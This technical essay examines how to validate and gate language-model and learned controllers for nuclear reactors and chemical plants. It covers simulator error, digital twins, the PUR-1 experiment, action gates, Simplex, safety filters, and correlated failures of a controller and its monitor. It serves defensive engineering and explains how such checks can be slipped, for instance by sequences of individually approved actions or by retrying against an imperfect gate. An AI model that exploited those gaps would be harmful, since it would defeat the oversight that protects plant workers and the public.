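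The rod-command model issues a single command, so it would leave power at 70%. A controller that measures the result and tries again can recover. Power is 10 points too low, so the controller uses the simulator's ratio and withdraws the rods 6 steps. In the altered core, those steps add 15 points, which brings power to 85%. The next correction lowers it to 77.5%. If r is the plant's true response divided by the simulated one, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − r. Here r is 1.5, so each correction halves the error and reverses its sign. The error shrinks toward zero as long as r stays between 0 and 2. This is why control engineers worry less about a wrong rod worth than about a biased power reading.

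### Comparing simulations with experiments

Nuclear engineers validate a simulation by comparing it with experiments, starting with single phenomena, such as heat transfer from one heated rod, and working up through scaled-down test facilities to measurements on reactors. They also measure the rod worths in the new core after each refuelling and compare them with the predictions. The measured worth of one bank is typically accepted if it is within about 15% of the prediction, so the 20% in the example is pessimistic but not unreasonable.

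Measurements need interpretation too. For *Study of flux redistribution and shadowing effect in rod worth measurements* (2023), Stefani, Carvalho and colleagues dropped a control bank into a Brazilian research reactor that runs at under 100 watts and calculated the bank's worth separately from each of four neutron detectors around the core. One detector gave 3,007 pcm and another 4,850, although the stated uncertainty of each was below 3%. The calculation assumes that a falling bank reduces the neutrons in the same proportion everywhere, but it reduces them most near the bank.

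Stefani and colleagues corrected for this with factors from a simulation. The corrected results still differed by as much as 11.3% from a reference measurement, which the group made by withdrawing rods slightly and timing the rise in power. The reference matters because if engineers correct a measurement with a simulation and then use the corrected measurement to validate the same simulation, the correction can mask an error in the simulation.

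### The 95/95 criterion

Some inputs to the code remain uncertain after validation, such as the heat from decaying fission products or the resistance to heat flow between fuel and cladding. In an accident analysis, engineers therefore run the code many times, drawing these inputs at random from their uncertainty ranges. For a loss of coolant, they record the highest cladding temperature in each run. US rules limit this temperature to 1,204 °C. The usual standard, called 95/95, is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results lie below the limit.

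The simplest way to meet it takes 59 runs, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. The chance that N random runs all miss the hottest 5% of possible results is 0.95ᴺ, which first falls below 5% at N = 59. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is 1,100 °C, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results lie below 1,100 °C. The required number of runs does not depend on how many inputs vary or on the shape of the distribution. Using the second-highest result, which is less sensitive to a single extreme run, takes 93 runs. Bounding three quantities jointly, such as temperature, oxidation and hydrogen production, takes 124.

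The remaining 5% is tolerable in an accident analysis because it applies only if a rare accident happens, but it is far too much for an agent that issues commands every day. In the rod example, suppose the worth and the feedback can each lie anywhere within 20% of their simulated values, with all values equally likely. The 12-step command then causes a severe excursion in 1 of every 70 possible cores. This satisfies the 95/95 criterion, and 59 random runs would have a 43% chance of containing no severe excursion.

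The practice of varying uncertain inputs is still worth adopting. Developers can sample new values for rod worth, feedback strength, sensor bias and actuator delay in every test run. The bound on the agent's failure rate then covers uncertainty in those quantities, provided the ranges are realistic, but it does not cover effects that the simulator's equations leave out.

### Simulators for training operators

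Every nuclear operator trains in a replica control room driven by a simulator, so simulators are an obvious place to test an agent. The American simulator standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, sets numerical tolerances for steady operation. For transients, it mainly requires that readings move in the right direction and that alarms and automatic actions occur when they would at the plant. Operators and instructors also compare the simulator with records of real events and correct differences that would mislead trainees.

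A simulator can pass these tests and still be unfit for approving a controller. If it shows power falling to 76% instead of 80%, a trainee still learns the right lesson and makes the next adjustment by eye. For an agent that issues a single command, the same error would use up half the margin to a severe excursion. The standard's tests also concentrate on the manoeuvres and faults in the training programme, whereas an agent may choose unusual combinations of rod speed, boron and feedwater whose simulated effects no instructor has compared with plant data. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it favours commands that score well in the simulator, including those that succeed only because of a modelling error.

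Halldale reports that, under an agreement with GSE Solutions, Nuclearn plans to use simulator access and data to build decision support for operators and to explore large numbers of scenarios for risk analysis. Nuclearn's co-founder Jerrold Vincent calls simulators one of the richest sources of plant-specific data for an AI system. He is probably right, but these simulators are built to the tolerances of a training tool, so a plant that used their data as safety evidence would have to validate the simulator again for that purpose.

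### Second simulators and digital twins

Success in a second simulator only partly resolves these doubts. It rules out some programming errors and quirks of one code, but simulators often share equations, nuclear data and simplifications, so both can make the same errors in predicting the plant's behavior. Lee and colleagues' second simulator was also simpler than their first, and they retrained the model for it.

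Measurements at PUR-1 show that a model can agree closely with a simulator and still be much less accurate for the real reactor. In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a fast neural network to reproduce the neutron distribution that a detailed simulation calculates for any set of rod positions. Over the whole reactor, the network differed from the simulation by 3.62% on average. The group had also irradiated more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core and measured the neutrons each received. Against these measurements, the network was off by 17.81% on average and the detailed simulation by 6.75%. Part of the difference arises because the foils were at the edge, where neutrons are few and percentage errors tend to be larger, but the 3.62% alone would still have made the network seem much more accurate than the foil measurements justify.

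The network belongs to a digital twin, a model that runs alongside a physical system and updates itself from live measurements. Theos and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which data must flow both ways and a model that only receives data is a "digital shadow". Every hour of operation tests a twin's predictions, which is an advantage over an ordinary simulator. The PUR-1 twin twice followed the reactor from shutdown to 10% power, then to 65%, and back to zero. Its power predictions differed from the instrument readings by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attribute this primarily to possible errors in the rod-worth curves, the same kind of mismatch as in the worked example, and to errors that add up from one part of the twin to the next.

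The group had aimed for accuracy above 90%, which an average error of 9.2% just meets. A digital twin with that average error would be poorly suited to checking an agent whose commands should end within 5% of the requested power. The average also doesn't show how large the error can get, and the group reports that forecasts are most sensitive to rod-worth and sensor errors during transients. They conclude that offline validation is insufficient because the plant can move beyond the conditions in the training data, and that engineers need to reassess such models against new measurements.

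The term "digital twin" also covers models of reactors that do not exist. AROMA-GPT, developed by Zavier Ndum Ndum at Texas A&M University, connects a language model to a physics-based model of an advanced reactor, a store of technical documents and specialised software tools. It monitors the simulated reactor and suggests actions to a person, who makes the decisions. In the university's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026), Ndum describes the twin as a virtual testbed for difficult cases that are hard to try on a physical plant today, and says that he adjusted the definition of a digital twin for this purpose. Such a testbed is a sensible place to find an agent's mistakes early, but it leaves all four gaps open because there is no plant to supply measurements. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous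 Systems*, reports similar limitations in factory automation. His agents achieved high command accuracy in case studies, but they depended on precise digital models and needed people to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

### A test loop with a language model as adviser

A physical test loop is closer to an operating plant than a simulator is, because it has real pumps, sensors and delays, but it poses no nuclear hazard. Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one at Texas A&M, described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*. Four electric heaters totalling 15.7 kilowatts warm water in a transparent chamber, and two further loops carry the heat away. A motor moves a dummy control rod. The group matched a physics code to the loop and trained a small neural network to forecast the next ten seconds, using a dataset of 3,706 time steps, about an hour of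 data.

On its own, the physics code predicted the primary loop's outlet temperature to within 0.7 °C on average. The network sped up the twin about 600-fold, but in a test that raised power from zero, its temperature errors averaged 3.15 °C. It predicted a heating power of 5,332 watts, 6.6% above the true value of 5,000. For electrical output, which the group estimates from the heat in the last loop, it predicted 1,096 watts instead of 1,889, or 42% too low. Validation of the slow code evidently did not carry over to the fast version. In another test, the forecasts lagged about 3% behind a series of power reductions. Lim and colleagues attribute this to actuator delays that the training data only partly represent. A purely simulated test can miss this sort of error.

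The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, acted as an adviser. It received 31 live measurements and the twin's forecast, but had no tools to control the loop. When asked about a planned power increase from idle, it recommended moving the rod to 65.91% and raising heating power to about 5.33 kilowatts. Both numbers came directly from the twin, so the advice included the twin's 6.6% error uncorrected. GPT-4o also described the idle loop as producing insufficient heat, because it compared the current state with a forecast for a higher power.

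Lim and colleagues say the model gave detailed guidance, including increases of 5% followed by 30-second holds, but the answer they print recommends only a gradual change. They also report that it flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow, but give no count. The experiment shows that a language model can turn live plant data into a readable summary, but it is weak evidence that the model's advice is good.

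### Remote control of a research reactor

An experiment at PUR-1 went further in July 2026, when a learned controller adjusted the power of a real reactor. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor in real time* (2026), the team began with a conventional automatic control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model running in physics simulation software. Computers in Idaho, connected to the reactor in Indiana through a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia, calculated the movements of an auxiliary rod. The task was to hold power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) follows the laboratory's account closely and adds no independent check.

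The design limited which equipment the controller could command. Theos and colleagues explain that data leave the reactor's own control system through a one-way link, so no command can travel back to its three ordinary control rods. Commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig moves a rod, a sealed plastic container of indium foils, which changes reactivity slightly. One of the group's controllers for this rod repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the reactor, and for that controller they set limits on power, added reactivity and the rate of power change. The reactor's licence adds a safety limit, shutdown settings and reactivity limits, which Townsend (2019) lists in *Technical Specifications for the Purdue University Reactor, PUR-1*. The laboratory's announcement includes neither numerical limits for the reinforcement-learning controller nor the length of the run,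 so the demonstration cannot support an estimate of the failure rate.

The reactor's safety systems could override the controller throughout. US rules also require a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor. In slides for a programme review, Chatzidakis (2026) lists three licensed operators on the Purdue team, including himself. The slides also describe a related semi-autonomous design, in which fixed rules narrow the available actions, a neural network forecasts the effect of each, and a scoring program discards any that would break a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. PUR-1 also has a language model, which answers questions about logs, procedures and live data but does not help choose rod movements.

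The demonstration best tested the equipment between the algorithm and the rod. Theos and colleagues found that the rod's ultrasonic position sensor picked up reflections from nearby objects, so they had to filter its signal and move the sensor. They allow one second for each cycle of measuring, calculating and sending. In separate tests, sending encrypted data from the reactor took about 0.39 seconds on average, which left 0.61 seconds for everything else. When data packets go missing, a program estimates the reactor's state from its last known values until new ones arrive. Language-model developers seldom test for sensor errors, transmission delays or missing data.

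The physics differs much more from that of a power plant. PUR-1 usually runs at about 1 kilowatt, according to Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License*, and even its licensed limit is roughly a 250,000th of a large power reactor's heat output. At such low power, the fuel barely warms and little xenon forms. After a small rod withdrawal, power keeps climbing until the rod moves back, instead of settling at a new level as in the worked example. Holding PUR-1 steady is therefore weak evidence of how a controller would handle the temperature feedback and xenon of a power reactor.

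### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent runs on live plant data, but its outputs don't control any equipment. Engineers at Purdue University have done something close to this by monitoring the PUR-1 reactor from another building while an algorithm predicted an indicator of its power. At a power plant, shadow operation would expose the agent to frozen readings, missing values, maintenance work and shift changes, which simulators tend to leave out.

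The agent is hard to score because the plant never carries out its commands. Comparing them with what the operators did would penalise commands that are different but equally good, so it is better to test them in a simulator. Each time the operators move a rod, engineers record the plant's state and load it into the simulator. They first simulate the operators' movement and compare the result with what the plant did, which measures the simulator's error in that situation. They then simulate the agent's command from the same state. If the simulator was off by 2% on the operators' movement, the engineers know roughly how far to trust its prediction for the agent's command, provided the two commands are not too different.

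Shadow operation is slow. At a plant with five rod movements a day, collecting 2,000 comparisons takes 400 days, and a dropped rod may never occur in that time. Shadow operation also cannot show how the agent handles the results of its own commands, because the operators keep returning the plant to a state they chose.

A natural next step is for the agent to advise operators, as conventional software already does. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) describes OAPS, a system that gives control-room operators at pressurised-water reactors real-time recommendations based on calculated strategies. Once operators act on recommendations, the plant's response provides evidence about the quality of the advice. But that response also depends on the operators' judgement in rejecting some recommendations, so the plant needs to log the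 rejected ones too.

### Limited live control

When an agent finally moves equipment, its authority should be small enough that even its worst command is tolerable. In the worked example, mechanical stops might confine the agent's bank to three steps either side of its starting position. With the strong rods and the weak feedback, the largest possible change is

3 · 30/12 = 7.5 points

however bad the command. That argument depends on the stops and on a pessimistic estimate of rod worth, and needs no evidence about the language model. (An action gate can enforce tighter limits that vary with the state of the plant.)

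Engineers also introduce new reactor hardware in stages. For MARVEL, a microreactor project at Idaho National Laboratory, they installed the control drums and a central shutdown absorber on a test stand to check speed, precision and emergency shutdown. Nuclear Engineering International reports that further tests follow on the primary cooling system, then with the reactor critical but dry, and then with coolant. Adjustable hard stops limit the maximum reactivity early in the core's life, and engineers move them outward as the fuel burns up. An agent's authority could grow the same way, with each extension depending on the previous stage's results. If the model changed, the operator would have to go back to an earlier stage.

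### Learned controllers already in use

Researchers have explored learned controllers for reactors since at least the 1990s, as Lee and colleagues note, but the longest field record comes from chemical plants. In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a reinforcement-learning program run a distillation column for 35 days at a plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators had previously set the column's valves by hand, because conventional controllers could not balance the liquid level against the use of waste heat. In March 2023, after the program had operated for roughly a year, the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials had adopted it permanently. They reported that the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control.

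In 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In preliminary tests, they reduced the use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%.

These results show that learned controllers can run real process equipment for months, through changes of season. They come from the supplier and its customers, who have a strong incentive to publicise savings and little incentive to report how often operators took over. The ENEOS result also concerns a single column, and a year without failure is weak evidence about the next decade. Operators who distrust a distillation column's controller can usually take over by hand with time to spare, so its mistakes are less likely to cause harm.

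Tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields, test controllers at higher speeds and with less room for error. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a network trained entirely in simulation had commanded the magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second, in experiments that lasted a few seconds at most. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning controller that regulated the plasma's pressure and an insulating layer within the plasma on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The controller was trained in a simulator, and in the experiment it fully determined the actuator commands every 50 milliseconds, within safety limits that engineers had written into the control software.

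The Chinese experiment in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) deals directly with the mismatch between simulator and machine. The researchers built their simulator from records of real plasma discharges and trained a controller in it to keep the plasma at the right height. They then added a conventional correction outside the network, which grows for as long as the position stays off target:

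command = network output + K · (sum of past errors)

With the correction, the controller kept the plasma stable over multiple discharges. In the rod example, a similar correction term would keep adjusting the rods until the displayed power reached 80%, whatever the true rod worth. It would do the same if the displayed power were biased.

The engineering around these controllers transfers well to language-model agents, because the hard limits, the separate actuator at PUR-1 and the correction for simulator error do not depend on what sort of program proposes the command. The controllers' reliability record does not transfer, because the usual controller is a small network that receives a fixed set of numbers and always returns another set of numbers, whereas a language model can misread a sentence or write a command that no program can parse. Reinforcement learning also exposes a controller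 to the consequences of its own earlier commands over thousands of simulated runs, but Lee and colleagues' rod-command model learned from recorded examples, one command at a time.

Language models are too slow for some uses. The one that ran Lee and colleagues' tabletop generator wrote a new pump setting about every seven seconds. That is fast enough for a distillation column or for gradual changes in reactor power, but it would miss the one-second cycle at PUR-1 and is far too slow for a tokamak.

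## Checks that stand between the agent and the plant

Mechanical stops limit what any single command can do, but engineers have to set them for the worst case. An action gate can be more flexible, for example by allowing a rod withdrawal at 80% power and blocking the same one at 100%. But it needs current information about the plant, so it can fail in ways that a mechanical stop cannot.

### One command, step by step

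Suppose a reactor is at 98% power, the operators want 100%, and the agent proposes withdrawing a rod bank by five steps. In a well-designed system, the agent has no connection to the rod drives. It can only write a short structured message that gives the bank, the direction, the number of steps, when the readings it used were taken, and when the command expires.

A small program first checks each message's format and range. It rejects a message with a missing field or a movement of 50 steps, but it can't detect a well-formed mistake, such as "withdraw" where "insert" was needed.

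The next check covers interlocks, rules that forbid an action while some condition holds. For instance, rods may not move outward while a power channel is out of service or while operators are diluting the boron. This check misses any condition nobody wrote a rule for, and it doesn't account for how the plant will respond. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature target within the permitted range that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at full capacity.

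The gate therefore also predicts the result by copying the plant's current state into a simulator and running it forward. With the rod worth and feedback from the earlier example, five steps add 5 · 25/15 = 8.3 points and take power to about 106%. If the limit is 110%, the command passes. With the stronger rods and weaker feedback, the same five steps add 12.5 points and take power to 110.5%. A gate should use the pessimistic values and reject the command, especially as one step would have been enough. The prediction can still fail if the simulator or the copied state is wrong, or if the harm comes after the simulated period ends.

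If the gate rejects a command, it usually returns the reason and lets the agent try again. This is useful when the first proposal was a slip. But each new attempt also gives an imperfect gate another chance to accept something bad. If the gate wrongly accepts 2% of bad proposals and the agent makes six of them in a row, the chance that one gets through is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

so the number of attempts needs a limit.

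When the agent reaches that limit or answers too late, a simpler, verified fallback controller takes over. At a reactor, this could be the existing automatic rod control. Leaving the rods where they are may not be safe, because after an increase in power the core destroys xenon faster than it forms, and power can keep rising for hours unless something inserts the rods.

The protection system backs up these checks and acts on its own measurements, regardless of what the agent and the gate have done. But it responds only when a reading it monitors crosses a limit, and some dangerous conditions develop while all of those readings are normal.

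### Sequences, wrong readings and late answers

A series of individually harmless commands can produce one such condition. Suppose the agent inserts a rod bank by one step, dilutes the boron slightly to restore power, and repeats this forty times. Power stays at 100% throughout, and a gate that checks one command at a time would allow every step. But the bank is now 40 steps deeper in the core, so less of it remains to drop in during an emergency shutdown. Plants limit rod insertion for this reason, and a gate needs the same kind of limit on the bank's total position, in addition to any limit on single movements.

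A wrong state estimate can defeat several checks at once. If the gate and the agent read the same faulty power channel, the agent proposes the wrong command and the gate's prediction starts from the same wrong value, so the command appears correct to both.

Language models often answer late, and checking their answers can add to the delay. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used OpenAI models to set the power of two small laboratory heaters. Replies took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters, and up to 73, but only 12 on average with a simulation that paused while the model worked. The real heaters stayed on while the model revised a rejected answer, so the new readings conflicted with the expected ones, which led to more revisions and further delay.

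A gate can discard expired commands and check the rest against fresh readings rather than the ones the agent used. Safety also depends on which command stays in force until a new one is accepted. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat a slow reply as an ordinary control delay and a failed call as a lost data packet, after which the last accepted setting continues to apply. That works for a setting such as "hold 98% power", which a conventional controller can keep pursuing. It would be dangerous for "keep withdrawing the control rods", so the agent's message format should not allow open-ended commands.

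### Simplex and a safety filter

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general arrangement, which he named Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify, and adds logic that switches to the simple one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

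Sha illustrates this with a sorting program. A fast but untrusted program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the fast program fails the check or takes too long, the list is sorted with bubble sort, which is slow but easy to prove correct. The final list is therefore correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

Control is harder than sorting because a plant cannot undo a bad move. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose that power must stay below 110%, that it can rise by at most 0.1 points per second, that the logic checks it every 30 seconds, and that the fallback controller needs 10 seconds to stop a rise. The logic must then switch whenever power exceeds

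110 − 0.1 · (30 + 10) = 106%

Below that level, the agent can take any action for the next 30 seconds. The argument depends on the maximum rate of rise, the power reading and the fallback controller, but requires no knowledge of the agent.

A safety filter changes the command instead of changing the controller. Let x be the power, L the limit and s the number of steps of withdrawal, and let b be the largest number of points that one step could add. The distance to the limit is h = L − x. The filter lets each move use up at most a fraction γ of that distance:

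next h ≥ (1 − γ) · h

Since a move adds at most b · s points, the condition holds whenever

s ≤ γ · (L − x) / b

With L = 110, x = 100, γ = 0.5 and b = 2.5, the filter allows two steps. If the agent asks for five, the filter sends two, and power rises to 105% at most. The next move can be at most one step, adding up to 2.5 points. Each move can at most halve the remaining distance to the limit, so power never passes 110%, however often the agent asks. Engineers call h a control barrier function. For a plant with many variables, a small optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the one the agent proposed.

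The proof fails if the reading is wrong. If the power channel reads 8 points too low and fractions of a step are possible, the filter allows a move of 3.6 steps at a true power of 100%, which can raise power to 109%. It then allows another 1.8 steps, which can raise power to 113.5%. The designer can subtract the largest plausible reading error from the distance, but with an allowance of 8 points, the filter permits only 0.4 of a step at a correct reading of 100%. Allowing for large sensor errors this way therefore prevents ordinary work, and a second, independent sensor is usually better.

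Power can also rise without any rod movement. If w is the most it could rise before the next decision, the condition becomes

s ≤ (γ · (L − x) − w) / b

At 109% with w = 1, the right-hand side is −0.2, so the filter has to insert the rods slightly even if the agent proposes nothing, which a gate that can only veto commands could not do.

### Results from simulated process plants

Chemical engineers have tested language-model agents with such gates more thoroughly than nuclear engineers have. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Its reactor becomes unstable without control, and recycled gas carries disturbances from one vessel to another. Conventional control loops moved the valves. The language model could adjust nine targets, switch on ready-made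 loops, run one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It made decisions after an alarm or every two hours, at most 12 times in a 48-hour run.

The gate checked ranges, step sizes and waiting times, and then simulated six hours with and without the proposed action. It vetoed any action that would cause or hasten a shutdown, or that would reduce an already thin margin on pressure or temperature. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. Each of the seven configurations went through the same 39 runs, which combined each of 13 scenarios with three patterns of sensor noise. In 15 of the runs, the disturbance would have settled without intervention.

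| Configuration | Runs without a trip, of 39 | Unneeded interventions, of 15 | Rejected proposals | Mean output, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Script of nine alarm rules | 39 | 4 | – | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 3 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 10 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 27 | 1,001 |
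| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 13 | 1,058 |

The language models and full conventional control both rescued nearly every run that the basic loops lost, and conventional control also produced more. A fixed script of alarm rules avoided trips as well as the models did, but the models were much better at naming the cause of a disturbance. Sonnet-5 at high effort ended 26 of its 39 runs with a correct diagnosis, compared with 3 for the script, although it reached and kept a correct diagnosis in only 22.

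All three trips with language models came from sequences of individually approved actions, and in each the liquid level in the stripper, a vessel near the end of the process, went too high or too low. In one, GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that needed no response. It took five actions between hours 4.0 and 9.6, and the stripper ran low and tripped at hour 16.5. That was 6.9 hours after the last action, beyond the gate's six-hour prediction. A longer prediction might not have been enough, because the gate compared each action with doing nothing. Once earlier actions have made a trip unavoidable, doing nothing leads to a trip as well, and the gate vetoes only actions that hasten it. (The paper is inconsistent about the gate's role. Alhazmi writes that none of the three tripped runs contained a rejected proposal, but also that the gate twice vetoed a proposal in one of them.)

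The experiment provides little evidence that the gate helped. With Sonnet-5 at high effort, the six-hour simulation vetoed none of 468 decisions, and all 39 runs still succeeded when Alhazmi removed the gate. The conditions were also favorable. The simulator started from the plant's exact state and was given the disturbance in advance, and every accepted action took effect after an assumed three-minute delay, however long the model took to reply.

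*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a gate that intervened far more often. The plant was a simulated 40-stage column that separates two liquids. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products, and a conventional controller steered the column toward them. The gate first simulated the next 30 minutes and tested nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If it predicted a violation, it substituted the last accepted targets. Rosenthal required a deployable system to make 95% of its decisions within 60 seconds.

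Without the gate, the agent's value depended on the task. When the column started far from its targets, the agent's accumulated purity error at the 95th percentile was 58.6, compared with 162.1 for linear model-predictive control, though a more advanced version of that method might have narrowed the gap. When the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances, the agent's error was 3.90 and the conventional controller's was 0.38. Power reactors mostly run steadily, so the second comparison is more relevant here. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super also did worse than conventional control at holding the column steady, but its error was only about twice as large.

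The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, or 32%. In 318 cases, it replaced an off-specification target with the specified one, which generally reduced the error or left it unchanged. In another 221, the proposed target already matched the specification, and the gate replaced it with the same target. In the other 51, the gate rejected the first proposal of a run and ended the run because it had no earlier target to reuse.

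Of these 590 blocks, 534 had the same cause. The specified purity of the top product and the gate's upper limit were both 0.99. After many disturbances, the conventional controller settled slightly above that value, and the gate counted this as a violation, although a slightly purer product is hardly an emergency. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal because the predicted purity exceeded the limit by 0.0005, even though the agent had requested exactly the specified product. Rosenthal recommends placing targets inside the safety limits, with a margin that covers the controller's normal overshoot.

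Rosenthal's gate also limited a real failure but did not correct it. After a 20% rise in feed flow at one operating point, in 6 of 10 runs the ungated agent treated the disturbed purity as its new target and followed it away from the specification. The gate accepted the early steps, because each looked stable for the next 30 minutes, and stopped the drift only when it neared a limit. This reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.49, but the last accepted target had already drifted, so the column stayed off specification. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, without any gate, eliminated the behaviour in all ten runs and reduced the median error to 0.13.

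The third study, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), concerns recovery from faults that a monitoring program has already identified. Two small OpenAI models proposed recovery plans for two simulated systems, a four-tank mixing unit and a stirred reactor. Each plan was tested in a simulation, and fixed rules checked the result against the interlocks and operating limits. Rejected plans went back to the model with the reason for rejection. For the reactor, a fixed fallback policy took over if the model used up its five retries, and the researchers counted this as a failure even if the plant kept running.

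GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run on the mixing unit and in 28 of 30 on the reactor. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 85% of the mixing runs and 77% of the reactor runs. The group reports 60 mixing runs per model but lists only five faults with ten runs each. Complete recoveries took 33 to 52 seconds on average, although a single reply took two or three. The group didn't test a conventional controller or rule-based script for comparison, so the results don't show that either plant needed a language model.

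Retrying did not always work. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections and recovered in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini recovered in four, and corrections did not help in any of the other six. On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a required pump or valve, but when the main pump was degraded, it often switched that pump on as well. Both models are now old, but the pattern still matters for gate design because a check that only confirms that the required equipment is on would have missed the extra pump.

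Of these studies, only a small pilot by Alhazmi tested a gate whose simulator differed from the plant it was protecting. The studies help explain the logic of gates, including how they handle targets set at a limit and sequences that pass when checked one step at a time, but they can't show how often a gate would predict wrongly at a real plant.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

As with the two protection systems at Sizewell B, the failure probabilities of successive checks can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. An agent that makes a dangerous proposal in 1 of 1,000 situations and a gate that misses 1 in 1,000 of those proposals would together fail in one situation in a million if their failures were independent. They usually are not, even when the two programs share no equipment.

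Suppose that 99% of situations are easy and 1% are hard, and that each program never fails in an easy situation but fails in a tenth of the hard ones. Each then fails in 1 of 1,000 situations overall. Both fail together in

0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the product. An unusual xenon pattern, for example, could confuse both an agent and a simulator because neither had met it before.

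Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. Channel A is complex and certainly has some chance of failing. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no relevant fault at all. Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that B is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect, so

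P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p · q

The last step works because q describes the program, not its behaviour on a particular demand. Whether B contains a fault is settled before any demand arrives. If p is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on this demand. With p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

The argument assumes that either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state, and that p and q are known. In practice assessors have to estimate both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two values will not be independent. Someone who has misunderstood the plant may be too optimistic about both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, c, the probability of a shared flaw that would defeat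 both:

P(both fail) ≤ c + (1 − c) · p · q

If c is only 1 in 10,000, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives bounds that don't require an estimate of the dependence between the assessor's beliefs, but they are more pessimistic as a result.

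For a control agent, channel A would be the language model and channel B a small part of the gate. A program that rejects any movement of more than three steps, or any position outside a fixed band, could be short enough to prove correct. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that never fails in operation, where failure means violating a critical claim in the assurance case. A range check might meet that definition for the claim "no command moves the bank by more than three steps". A gate that relies on a reactor simulator could not plausibly meet it, because the simulator's physics is approximate. Even perfect code does not help if it receives the wrong rod position.

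### Shared sensors, models and networks

Shared equipment is the most obvious source of c. If one power channel supplies both the agent and the gate, and a fault in it makes both fail, they fail together at least as often as that fault occurs, however good the two programs are. A shared simulator has a similar effect. In Alhazmi's experiment, the language model tried out actions in the same simulation that the gate used to judge them, so an error in the simulated physics would have affected both. Two gates may also miss the same hazard if they are built on the same language model, or on two models trained on similar data.

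Trouble on a shared network can disable several controllers at once, as happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 2006. On 19 August, both recirculation pumps at Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor, stopped. These pumps drive water through the core, and operators shut the reactor down manually after losing them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Information Notice 2007-15 attributes the loss to excessive traffic on the plant's computer network, which made the controllers of both pumps' variable-speed drives unresponsive. A controller for the equipment that purifies the feedwater was on the same network and also failed. The utility could not establish whether that device had flooded the network or whether traffic from elsewhere had disabled all three controllers. It later installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching them.

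The two pump controllers shared a network, so their failures could not be treated as independent. If they had been independent, and each had failed on, say, one day in 1,000, both would have failed on the same day about once in 2,700 years. The fault was in ordinary control equipment outside the protection system, but it still forced the operators to shut down the reactor manually, which they did successfully.

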